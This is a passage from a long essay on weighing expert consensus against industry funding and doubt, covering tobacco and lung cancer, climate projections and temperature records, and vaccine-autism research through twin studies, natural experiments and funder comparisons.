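The 1958 report is less open to this objection, because it describes the opinions of everyone its authors met, including the dissenter. The companies also had a chance to produce other documents in court. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for 50 years, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

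An admission that hurts a company in one way can help it in another. Time's *TOBACCO* quotes Patrick O'Neil-Dunne, technical director of the British cigarette maker Rothmans, saying publicly that the evidence linking heavy smoking to lung cancer could "no longer be refuted". Rothmans was promoting its filter cigarette in Canada at its competitors' expense. In 1958 a Philip Morris scientist pointed out that a firm with a safe cigarette could attack rivals that had none. Rodgman and Teague had less to gain, since neither was trying to sell a safer brand to the managers who read their reports.

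### The programme at the American Medical Association

In 1964 six cigarette companies pledged $10 million to a foundation of the American Medical Association, the main organisation of US doctors, for research on tobacco and health. They later raised the total to about $18 million. Outside scientists chose the projects. The programme's committee concluded in its final report in 1978 that most of the research supported an important role for smoking in chronic lung disease. It also called smoking a grave danger to people who already had coronary disease.

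This is good evidence that the results did not depend on what the funders wanted, though it mostly concerns diseases other than lung cancer. The money may still have influenced the AMA itself. Alan Blum, a physician and historian of tobacco, told the Cancer History Project that the AMA was virtually silent about smoking from 1964 to 1979 because it was taking the tobacco companies' money.

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Little directed, avoided unwelcome results more simply, by mostly funding research that didn't test its doubts about whether smoking caused disease. According to Brandt, it spent most of its money on genetic and environmental theories of cancer and rarely studied cigarettes and disease directly.

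### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested some of his own doubts. He had endorsed McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of the hockey stick, and he distrusted the thermometer record. Volunteers recruited by the blogger Anthony Watts had found that most US weather stations were badly placed, some near car parks or air-conditioning vents. Cities had grown up around others. The groups that calculated global averages used only some of the available stations and adjusted many of the readings.

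In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth set up Berkeley Earth to repeat the calculation. Its first phase cost about $620,000. The largest private donation, $150,000, came from a foundation of Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had funded opponents of climate policy. Before the results came out, Watts wrote that he would accept them even if they proved him wrong.

The team used about 39,000 stations, more than five times as many as the main existing dataset, and handled sudden jumps in a record differently. Suppose a station averages 10.0°C, then moves to a hill and averages 9.4°C. Other groups would estimate the effect of the move and adjust the figures. Muller's team split the record at the move and treated the two pieces as separate stations, which removed the false drop of 0.6°C without anyone choosing a correction. A statistical model then combined all the pieces, giving less weight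 to erratic ones. This answers Lindzen's complaint about selective corrections fairly well, because the program applied the same rule whether a jump made the record warmer or cooler.

The team announced its results in October 2011. The land had warmed by 0.90 ± 0.05°C between the 1950s and the 2000s, close to the figures from NASA, the US weather agency and the University of East Anglia. To test for the effect of cities, the researchers compared the full record with one from only very rural stations. They estimated that urban growth had changed the global land trend by −0.10 ± 0.24°C per century. The estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and its sign is the opposite of what Muller had feared.

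In 2012 Muller went further and wrote in *The New York Times* that humans had caused almost all of the warming. The evidence for this was weaker. His team had found that carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions together matched the shape of the temperature curve well, and that including the sun's activity did not improve the match, but a good match does not rule out other explanations. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked with the team, publicly disagreed with this conclusion. Watts rejected even the 2011 results, objecting that the team had announced them before peer review and had analysed 60 years of data when his survey was a reliable guide to station quality for only 30 of them.

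Newspapers presented Muller as a converted sceptic, which was only partly true. He had already written in a December 2003 magazine column that carbon dioxide would probably prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history, and he had doubted the measurements much more than the theory. Doubters who change their minds also get more attention than those who don't. If a hundred doubters study a question and five are converted, the news may cover only those five.

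Some scientists have moved the other way. In 2005 Curry co-wrote a well-known paper reporting an increase in strong hurricanes as the sea warmed, but later became one of the field's most prominent critics. Counting converts is therefore a poor way to settle the matter. Berkeley Earth's temperature curve is better evidence, because anyone can download the data and the program, and the team did not know in advance what the result would be.

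### Exxon's projections

Exxon's scientists began studying the greenhouse effect in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared observed temperatures with the projections that company scientists had reported in internal documents and journals between 1977 and 2003. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent of them were consistent with later observations.

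They also gave each projection a skill score. A projection that exactly matches the observed trend scores 100 percent, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. For example, if someone projects 0.20°C per decade and the actual trend is 0.18°C, the error is 0.02/0.18, or 11 percent, and the score is 89 percent. Exxon's projections averaged 72 percent, at least as good as those of government and university scientists from the same period.

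Lindzen's argument about government funding does not explain these projections, because an oil company paid for them. Exxon's managers wanted a reputation for serious research, but that was a reason to get the answer right. In public, though, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections were based on unproven models or speculation. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

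The projections were only a partly independent check on the science, because Exxon's scientists collaborated with academics and some of the projections reproduced the results of outside models. If the whole field had made a mistake about clouds, Exxon's scientists would probably have made it too. Supran and Oreskes are longstanding critics of ExxonMobil, but the company's scientists published many of the projections themselves, so others can check them.

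### Vaccines in monkeys

SafeMinds, an American group founded by parents who suspected that mercury in vaccines causes autism, spent about $250,000 over ten years on a study of infant rhesus macaques, with other autism groups and private families also contributing. Some of the researchers had earlier run a pilot study of 20 monkeys. Those given a hepatitis B vaccine containing thimerosal were slower to develop some newborn reflexes, so the funders had some reason to expect a larger study would find harm.

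Bharathi Gadad and colleagues published the main results in 2015. They divided 79 male infant macaques into six groups. Sixteen received only salt water injections. Two groups of twelve received the full set of vaccines that American children got in the 1990s, one on the human timetable and the other on a compressed timetable to account for macaques developing about four times as fast. Another twelve received only the vaccines containing thimerosal, fifteen received only MMR, and the last twelve followed the 2008 schedule.

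Observers recorded how the animals behaved together and found no autism-like behaviour. Pathologists later examined parts of the brain in which other researchers had reported differences in people with autism, and found no differences in the animals' tissue. A companion paper on reflexes and learning also reported no consistent harm.

Unlike the surveys of children, this was an experiment. Parents' choices could not affect which monkeys got the vaccines, so the bias that Jain's study found could not make the vaccines look safe. But the study was small, with only 63 vaccinated monkeys. If vaccines caused autism in 1 monkey in 100, the chance of seeing no cases among them would be 0.99⁶³, or about 53 percent. If vaccines caused it in 1 in 20, the chance would be only about 4 percent. The result is decent evidence against a common effect in macaques but weak evidence against a rare one, and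 nobody knows how closely a monkey's behaviour can resemble autism.

SafeMinds did not accept the result. Its president, Sallie Bernard, said that most infants tolerate vaccines but that the data might hide a few animals that had reacted badly, and she wanted to examine the individual records more closely. Her objection has some merit, because 63 animals are too few to rule out a rare reaction. But a harm that rare would be easier to detect in studies of hundreds of thousands of children, and the Danish studies of that size found no sign of it.

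### Five critics at the Department of Energy

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, a former head of a fracking company, recruited five critics of mainstream climate science to review the subject. They were Curry, McKitrick, the physicist Steven Koonin, and John Christy and Roy Spencer, who compile one of the satellite temperature records at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Wright's department published their report on 29 July, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal the legal basis for federal limits on car emissions, its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

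The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that climate models overestimate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that warming will do less economic damage than most people believe. They also suggested that natural variation might explain more of the recent warming than the IPCC estimates. Only this last argument directly addresses whether people are the main cause.

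More than 85 scientists, coordinated by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded on 2 September with a chapter-by-chapter review of the report that ran to over 400 pages. They accused its five authors of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting papers. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth, objected to the treatment of his paper, which had found that past models predicted warming well. The five had used a single figure from its supplementary material to cast doubt on models. They had also stressed that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and the reviewers replied that the report gave too little weight to the damage that heat and drought do to crops.

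On 17 September the National Academies published an assessment that they had initiated and funded themselves. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since strengthened. They described the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases as beyond scientific dispute.

Counting five against 85 does not settle this. Wright picked people with well-known views, who would probably have written a critical report whether or not the mainstream was right, so their verdict is little evidence either way. The scientists who volunteered to answer them had also made up their minds, and the Academies drew their panel from the profession that the critics accuse of herding. The specific complaints are more useful because a reader can check what Hausfather found in his paper. Christy and Spencer's temperature record is also better evidence than their opinions, because they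 have a strong motive to look for errors that exaggerate the warming, and their record still shows the lower atmosphere warming.

In 1962 both sides could remove names, but Wright chose all five members himself. US law requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and meet in public. In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and Wright dissolved the group a few weeks later. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law. The five members did not withdraw their main claims.

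The EPA repealed the 2009 finding anyway, on 12 February 2026. It based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act and said it was not relying on the five critics' report. Environmental and health groups then challenged the repeal in court.

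## Predictions and natural experiments

People who read both the Energy Department's report and its critics still had to decide which experts to trust. A prediction can avoid that problem if rival theories imply different results and the outcome is not yet known. A natural experiment can also avoid it, when a change that researchers did not arrange separates a suspected cause from other possible causes.

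### Women's lung cancer

In 1957 Fisher pointed out that lung cancer was rising faster among men than among women. Over the previous fifty years, he wrote, women's smoking had increased greatly and men's had increased little, if at all. He argued that if smoking had caused the rise in lung cancer, the rise should have been steeper among women. He admitted that his own genetic explanation could not account for the rise either.

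In 1960 Little drew a prediction from the smoking theory. More and more women had been smoking for 20 or 30 years, so the gap between the sexes in lung cancer "should narrow", but it was widening. He took this as strong evidence that men are naturally more susceptible, and mentioned their single X chromosome as a possible reason. He noted that others expected women to die of lung cancer as often as men once they had smoked as long and as heavily.

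Both arguments gave too little weight to the delay between smoking and disease. The damage accumulates over decades, so a country's lung cancer rate largely reflects how people smoked a generation earlier. Fisher also seems to have counted all kinds of tobacco. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports that British men already smoked heavily in the nineteenth century, but mostly pipes and cigars, and switched to cigarettes in the early twentieth. A woman of 60 in 1957 had grown up when few women smoked.

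Little anticipated this reply and called the delay "a great statistical convenience", since estimates of its length ran from 10 years to 40. This was a fair objection, because an adjustable delay can explain away almost any result for a while. But it could not have explained away another forty years in which women smoked heavily and did not catch up with men.

By 2000–2010, smoking had become about as dangerous for American women as for men. *Study Looks at 50-Year Trends in Smoking-Related Mortality* (American College of Cardiology, 2013) reports that, compared with women who had never smoked, women who smoked were 2.73 times as likely to die of lung cancer in 1959–1965, 12.65 times as likely in 1982–1988 and 25.66 times as likely in 2000–2010. The American Cancer Society notes that later generations of women started younger and smoked more each day, with consumption peaking in the 1980s.

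These figures are very hard to reconcile with a large inborn difference between the sexes. By Cornfield's bound, Fisher's gene would have to be more than 25 times as common among women who smoked as among women who never smoked. A defender of the gene might say that casual smokers gave up after 1964, leaving mostly carriers among those who still smoked, but the difference would still have to be that large.

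Rates for the whole population followed the same sequence. In the United States, lung cancer diagnoses began to fall in about 1990 among men but only in the mid-2000s among women. Targeted Oncology's *Progress in Lung Cancer* attributes this gap largely to women taking up smoking later. By 2021, lung cancer was slightly more common among women under 65 (15.7 cases per 100,000) than among men of that age (15.4), according to DocWire News' *2025 Cancer Statistics Report*. This crossover is weaker evidence because it partly reflects men quitting smoking, and differences in smoking do not seem to explain all of it.

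Supporters of the smoking theory had proposed a similar test before Fisher wrote. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, said it remained to be seen whether lung cancer would increase in Iceland over the next twenty years. Icelanders had taken up cigarettes later than the British, and lung cancer was still rare there. It later increased in both sexes.

### Twins who differed in smoking

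Identical twins share their genes, so they provide a direct test of Fisher's explanation. If a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking is harmless, a twin who smokes should be no more likely to get lung cancer than a twin who does not. If smoking causes the disease, most of the cases should be among the smokers.

For years, twin studies seemed to favour Fisher. Kaprio and Koskenvuo (1990), in *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease*, describe early Swedish reports that found little or no excess mortality among identical twins who smoked. A Danish study of 1,584 pairs in which only one twin smoked found no overall difference in deaths. But such pairs are scarce, the follow-up was short, and the Swedish smokers averaged only about seven cigarettes a day. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, wrote that the Swedish twins did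 not support Fisher, but that conclusion looks premature.

Kaprio and Koskenvuo followed Finnish twins from 1975 and combined their results with 21 years of Swedish data. Among identical pairs in which only one twin smoked, six smokers and no non-smokers had died of lung cancer. If smoking made no difference, the chance of all six deaths being among the smokers would be 1 in 64. Among fraternal pairs, 21 smokers and two non-smokers had died of it. The smokers had four or five more alcoholic drinks a month, but the twins hardly differed in personality, education or occupation.

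Six deaths are not many. *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, by Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, used far more data, from 115,407 twins in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In 3,274 identical pairs, only one twin had ever smoked. Lung cancer developed in 35 of the smokers and 5 of the non-smokers, and never in both twins of a pair. The researchers estimated that smoking multiplied the risk by 5.4 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0).

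The fraternal pairs make the result more convincing because they share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes explained the link, the ratio should have been well above 1 in fraternal pairs and 1 in identical pairs, but it was 5.0 and 5.4 respectively. Something other than genes might still have led one twin both to smoke and to develop cancer, but that would be a different explanation from Fisher's.

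Fisher was right that genes influence smoking. *Genetic Influences on Smoking Behavior and Nicotine Dependence*, a review, reports that in the early twin studies, genetic differences accounted for an average of 53 percent of the variation in smoking. Some genes affect both smoking and lung cancer, as he had suggested. One variant of CHRNA5, a gene for part of a nicotine receptor, leads smokers to smoke more, and each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by roughly 30 percent. But Hjelmborg and colleagues note that researchers have linked the variant to lung cancer only among smokers, so it seems to do most of its harm through smoking. Its effect is also far too small to produce a ninefold risk.

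The contribution of genes to lung cancer itself is less clear. *Genetic component of lung cancer*, a study of male twins, found no genetic effect on deaths from the disease, while Hjelmborg and colleagues attributed up to 41 percent of the variation in susceptibility among current smokers to genes. *The shared genetic architecture between epidemiological and behavioral traits with lung cancer* puts the figure at 8.3 percent, or 6.9 percent excluding regions of the genome related to smoking.

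### Inhaling and giving up

Fisher's other anomaly, that patients with lung cancer inhaled less often than other patients, lasted longer. The *British Medical Journal* had called it unexpected in a 1950 editorial. When Doll and Hill asked the British doctors about inhaling in 1957, the anomaly reappeared among heavy smokers. Among men who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, those who said they inhaled died of lung cancer at a yearly rate of 185 per 100,000, compared with 417 for those who said they did not. Among light smokers, inhalers had about twice the rate of non-inhalers. Doll and Peto published these results and wrote that it was uncertain whether the figures supported the smoking theory.

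Part of the answer was that smokers describe their own inhaling inaccurately. Carbon monoxide from smoke binds to haemoglobin in the blood, so the amount bound shows how much smoke reached the lungs. In early results that Doll and Peto cite, carbon monoxide was bound to 0.6 percent of haemoglobin in non-smokers, 4.6 percent in smokers who said they inhaled slightly or not at all, and 5.2 percent in deep inhalers who had smoked as many cigarettes. The smokers who reported little or no inhaling were therefore taking in most of what the deep inhalers did.

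That would explain a small difference between the groups, but not a lower risk for heavy smokers who inhaled. *Inhaling and lung cancer* (1983) measured 2,108 men and found that heavy smokers inhaled more than light smokers, regardless of whether they said they inhaled. It suggested that heavy smokers who inhale deeply carry some of the smoke past the main airways, where most of these cancers start. The evidence for this suggestion was indirect, so the anomaly is plausibly explained but not fully settled.

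Giving up smoking offers another test. Among the British doctors, men who had stopped for five to nine years died of lung cancer at 35 percent of the rate of men the same age who still smoked, and those who had stopped for at least 15 years died at 11 percent of that rate. After a man stops, his extra yearly risk stays roughly where it was, whereas it keeps growing in men who continue.

Fisher had dismissed the lower risk of ex-smokers as a restatement of the original link, since whatever makes people less inclined to smoke might also make them more inclined to stop. Doll and Peto could answer him by looking at the doctors as a group. Between 1951 and 1971, the doctors went from smoking 88 percent as much as other British men, on average, to 37 percent as much. Their lung cancer deaths, as a percentage of the number expected at national rates, fell by about 1.4 points a year, while the same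 measure for all other cancers showed no trend. The group had the same genes before and after its smokers quit, so Fisher's explanation gave no reason to expect the decline in lung cancer.

Researchers have also randomly assigned smokers to receive help with quitting, which is as close to an experiment on smoking as ethics allows. In the Lung Health Study, 5,887 American and Canadian smokers with early lung damage received either a ten-week quitting programme or ordinary care. After about 14 years, deaths from all causes were 8.8 per 1,000 people a year in the programme group and 10.4 in the ordinary care group. Most people in the programme kept smoking, which reduced the difference, and the trial was too small to give a clear result for lung cancer alone.

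### Past climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, only with temperatures recorded after each was published, so nobody could have adjusted the models to fit. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little. The projections averaged 69 percent on the skill score that Supran and colleagues later used for Exxon's projections.

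A climate projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modellers misjudged future emissions. Suppose a model projects 0.30°C of warming per decade, assuming that the heating effect of the gases will grow by 0.6 watts per square metre each decade. That is 0.5°C for each additional watt per square metre, so if the effect grows by only 0.4 watts, the same model implies 0.20°C. If the world then warms by 0.19°C, the projection was too high because of a poor emissions forecast, and the model's physics was good.

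After the researchers allowed for this, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened. The best-known projection to improve was the middle scenario of a 1988 paper by James Hansen, a NASA scientist. It projected about 50% more warming than occurred, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more of the industrial gases that governments restricted to protect the ozone layer.

The correction makes it easier for a projection to pass, because nobody knows precisely how much sunlight airborne particles have reflected, which leaves the estimate of actual heating uncertain. The uncorrected score of ten is therefore still relevant. Models also have known faults. Most simulate more warming high above the tropics than satellites have measured, and in 2022 Hausfather and others warned that some of the newest ones were too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

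In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's sea-level projections from the mid-1990s with satellite measurements. The middle projection was a rise of about 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the satellites measured about 9. The panel had underestimated how much ice the ice sheets would lose. If the field had been exaggerating to win grants, as Crichton and Lindzen suspected, one would expect the projection to have been too high.

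### A volcano and a wager

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in June 1991 and spread droplets through the upper atmosphere that reflected sunlight. Early in 1992 Hansen's group predicted that the world would cool by about half a degree by the end of that year and then recover. It cooled by roughly that much and recovered by the middle of the decade.

The eruption also tested a disagreement about water vapour. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so most climate scientists expect water vapour to amplify any warming or cooling. Lindzen had argued that the amplification might be absent or reversed. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues reported that the air had dried after the eruption, as the models implied. Their model produced too little cooling when they switched off the amplification. This is good evidence about water vapour, but a shock lasting two or three years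 is weaker evidence about slower processes, such as changes in the deep ocean.

Few critics made predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, believed that the sun controlled the climate and was about to weaken. In 2005 they bet the British climate modeller James Annan $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be cooler than 1998–2003. The sun did weaken as they had predicted, with its least active cycle in about a century, but the later period was about a quarter of a degree warmer, contrary to their theory.

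Annan had also tried to bet with Lindzen. By Annan's account, Lindzen would bet on cooling over twenty years only at odds of 50 to 1. At those odds, a bet on cooling breaks even if the chance of cooling is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A shrewd bettor asks for better odds than he needs, so the demand does not reveal how likely Lindzen thought cooling was, but it suggests he was not confident of it.

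### The heat of 2023 and 2024

Mainstream climate scientists have also made a recent error, underestimating how warm 2023 would be. The world was about 1.45°C warmer that year than in the late nineteenth century, and about 1.55°C warmer in 2024. Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's climate institute and one of Hausfather's co-authors, wrote in 2024 that the previous year had been about 0.2°C warmer than he and others had expected, and that they could not fully explain it.

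Scientists have since proposed several causes. A warm El Niño phase in the Pacific followed an unusually long cool one. In model simulations, Shiva Raghuraman and colleagues found jumps as large as that of 2023 in only 1.6 percent of cases, but in 10.3 percent when a long cool phase came first. Shipping rules introduced in 2020 cut sulphur pollution, which had been reflecting sunlight. Helge Goessling and colleagues pointed to a loss of low cloud, which left the planet darker than in any earlier year of the satellite record. Hansen argues that warming has sped up and that the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC believes, while other researchers think the evidence for higher sensitivity is weak. The year 2025 was slightly cooler than 2024, as expected after an El Niño, but still among the three warmest on record.

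This dispute is about how fast the planet is warming, and under all the main proposals greenhouse gases remain the cause of the long-term trend. It does show that experts can agree on the cause and still be seriously wrong about individual years. If the missing explanation turns out to be cloud loss caused by warming itself, the models will have been wrong about something important.

### After the vaccines were gone

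Japan stopped using its MMR vaccine in 1993 because the mumps component sometimes caused meningitis. *No effect of MMR withdrawal on the incidence of autism* (Hideo Honda, Yasuo Shimizu and Michael Rutter, 2005) examined the withdrawal in one district of Yokohama, where about 70 percent of children born in 1988 had received MMR and none of those born from 1993 onwards had. Japanese children continued to get single vaccines, which Wakefield had recommended as the safer choice.

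If MMR doubled the risk of autism, the 1988 rate would have been 1.7 times the rate without the vaccine, and withdrawing it should have cut diagnoses by about 41 percent. Diagnoses rose instead: by age seven, 48 to 86 of every 10,000 children born in 1988–1992 had been diagnosed with an autism spectrum disorder, compared with 97 to 161 of those born in 1993–1996.

Tests of thimerosal gave similar results. Denmark stopped using it in 1992, and autism diagnoses kept rising among children born afterwards. In the United States, manufacturers removed it from nearly all routine infant vaccines between 1999 and 2001. David Kirby, a journalist whose book had popularised the thimerosal theory, said in 2005 that the theory would be seriously weakened if the number of three- to five-year-olds receiving autism services in California had not fallen by 2007. The number had not fallen by then. Robert Schechter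 and Judith Grether reported in 2008 that 0.3 per 1,000 children born in 1993 were receiving these services at age three, compared with 1.3 per 1,000 born in 2003. Kirby later suggested that mercury from other sources might have hidden a decline.

Changes in diagnosis make all these trends hard to interpret. Psychiatrists broadened the definition of autism in the 1990s, and parents and teachers became more alert to it. Denmark adopted new diagnostic codes in 1994 and began counting outpatients in 1995. Stefan Hansen and colleagues estimated that these two changes explained 60 percent of the rise among Danish children born from 1980 to 1991. In California, Marissa King and Peter Bearman attributed about a quarter of the increase to children whom doctors would earlier have diagnosed only with intellectual disability.

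A rise in diagnosis could therefore hide a real fall in autism. If MMR raised the risk by 10 percent, its withdrawal in Yokohama would have lowered the rate by less than 7 percent, too little to detect while diagnoses were doubling. But many critics had claimed that vaccines caused most of the rise in autism. If that were true, diagnoses should have dropped sharply or at least levelled off. The withdrawals are good evidence against that claim, while the Danish studies of individual children are better at ruling out smaller effects.

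### How long the answers took

| Test | Question raised | Reasonably clear answer | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's lung cancer | 1957 | 1980s | About 30 |
| Identical twins | 1958 | 1990 | 32 |
| Inhaling | 1950 | 1983 | 33 |
| Cooling after Pinatubo | 1992 | About 1995 | 3 |
| Wager on solar cooling | 2005 | 2018 | 13 |
| MMR in Yokohama | 1998 | 2005 | 7 |
| Thimerosal in California | 1999 | 2008 | 9 |

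An observer in 1960 could have used men's history to estimate when women's lung cancer deaths would rise. British men took up cigarettes in large numbers around the start of the century, and their lung cancer deaths rose steeply from the 1920s. The same delay in women would have suggested a steep rise from the 1950s or 1960s. Hammond and Horn's study, which found a tenfold risk, and Cornfield's calculation were also in print, so a reasonable person would already have thought Fisher probably wrong, but would still have underestimated the danger. Doll and colleagues write that even in the 1980s researchers greatly underestimated the eventual effect of lifelong smoking on death rates, because they had not yet followed a population of lifelong smokers to the end of its life.

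Doubt was more reasonable in the early years of the climate debate. The IPCC said in 1990 that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. It was already well established that carbon dioxide traps heat, but someone could think the warming so far might be natural without ignoring the evidence. That position became much harder to defend over the next twenty years.

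Evidence on the vaccine question came soonest. Wakefield's paper of February 1998 described only twelve children. By June 1999, Brent Taylor and colleagues had examined 498 cases of autism in London and found no jump after Britain introduced MMR in 1988. Six years before the results from Yokohama, a parent could already have known that a large effect was unlikely.

Waiting for the strongest test can do harm. Doll and colleagues estimate that a man who stops smoking at 30 gains about ten years of life and one who stops at 60 gains about three. A smoker who was 30 in 1958 and waited for twin studies to test Fisher's theory before quitting would have been 62 when Kaprio and Koskenvuo published their results.

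## Studies of funding and findings

Outsiders can test whether funding has captured research. If money determines what researchers conclude, studies with different funders should reach different conclusions, and experts whose funders want the opposite answer should not join the consensus. Even before the twin studies, a smoker in 1958 could have asked who was paying the people on each side.

### How money can shape conclusions

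The crudest method is to withhold unwelcome results. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, by the pharmacologist Lisa Bero, describes a German laboratory that Philip Morris bought in 1970. Its coordinator reported findings to executives in the United States, who decided which to release. They released a study linking green tea to lung cancer, but not studies suggesting that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

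Selective publication can mislead readers even if each trial is sound. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency considered 38 of them favorable, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look favorable, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51 percent favorable.

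A funder can also choose questions whose answers can't hurt it, as Little's committee did. By 1994 the committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996). Many grantees said they felt no pressure, which is plausible given how little of their work concerned smoking. Company lawyers had more control over a separate set of "special projects", which received at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991.

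*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how industry funding can influence a field without any researcher being dishonest. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not changed, published a great deal and became influential, and even researchers without company money adopted his method. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands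 of people or more.

Holman and Bruner simulated 20 honest scientists comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45 percent of the time, and no treatment succeeds 50 percent of the time. But the scientists measure success in different ways, and some of their methods overstate the drug's success rate. A company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method gives the drug a success rate above a threshold, such as 48 percent. From time to time a scientist leaves, and her replacement learns the method of someone already there. The more trials a scientist runs, the more likely a newcomer is to learn her method.

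If 19 scientists run 75 trials each, and five of them use methods that favor the drug, a newcomer has a 26 percent chance of learning from one of those five. If a company pays each of the five to run 100 more trials, they run 875 of the 1,925 trials, and the chance rises to 45 percent. In the simulations, company money made the group less likely to settle on the better option, although no scientist changed a result or a belief to please a funder.

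Public money could make this worse. When a public agency funded every scientist who ran more than 75 trials, a scientist with 60 trials of her own could qualify by adding 20 that a company had paid for. The agency did much better if it ignored the company's trials when choosing whom to fund. In the model, companies know in advance which methods suit them, but in later simulations, companies that had to learn this from experience still shifted the consensus.

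This kind of selection supports the second premise of the herding charge, because a company would pick the same scientists whether or not its drug worked. But it has no effect if every available method gives the same answer.

### Comparing studies by funder

In a 1998 paper, Deborah Barnes and Bero compared 106 review articles on whether passive smoking, or breathing other people's smoke, is harmful. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After the researchers adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of that conclusion were 88 times as high for reviews with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). None of those four factors predicted the conclusion.

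Authors with ties to tobacco companies called passive smoking harmless 94 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for other authors. That made them about seven times as likely to do so, not 88 times, because the 88 is an odds ratio. The comparison doesn't establish whether the companies changed anyone's mind or recruited people who already had doubts. But it does show that their money made the consensus look weaker, since 63 percent of all 106 reviews called passive smoking harmful, compared with 87 percent of the reviews without tied authors.

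Suspicion of drug companies has some basis too. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review included 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

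The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got the treatment), so sloppy methods do not seem to explain the difference. A company might get a favorable result by comparing its drug with a weak rival or too low a dose of a good one. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies have reason to run expensive trials only of drugs they expect to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, which is harder to excuse.

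More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are not typical, because favorable results attract attention.

The effect in drug trials is much smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found, perhaps because a review article leaves more room for judgment than a trial does. Cochrane's evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether sponsors hide them (risk ratio 1.37, confidence interval 0.64 to 2.93). This uncertainty matters for the dispute over vaccines and autism, which is about harm.

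### Money and the tobacco finding

Cigarette companies were the richest funder and spent heavily, but most scientists still concluded that cigarettes kill, which suggests that funding did not determine conclusions about smoking. In 1954 British manufacturers gave £250,000 for research to the Medical Research Council, the government body that funded Doll and Hill. In 1957 the council announced that smoking was the most likely cause of the rise in lung cancer. The government also collected a large share of its revenue from tobacco duty, so it too had a reason to hope the link was false.

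Other industry bodies had similar trouble. In 1979 Gary Friedman, whose study the Council for Tobacco Research had funded, reported more heart disease among smokers than non-smokers. The council said in a press release that he had not suggested cause and effect. In Australia, the tobacco companies set up a research foundation with a scientific committee. *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019) reports that in 1988 the whole committee declared in a letter to a medical journal that smoking causes disease.

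The American Cancer Society, which ran Hammond and Horn's study, also had an interest in the result. It raises money to fight cancer, and an alarming finding may have helped it do so. But that interest can't explain why Doll and Hill found much the same thing with government money.

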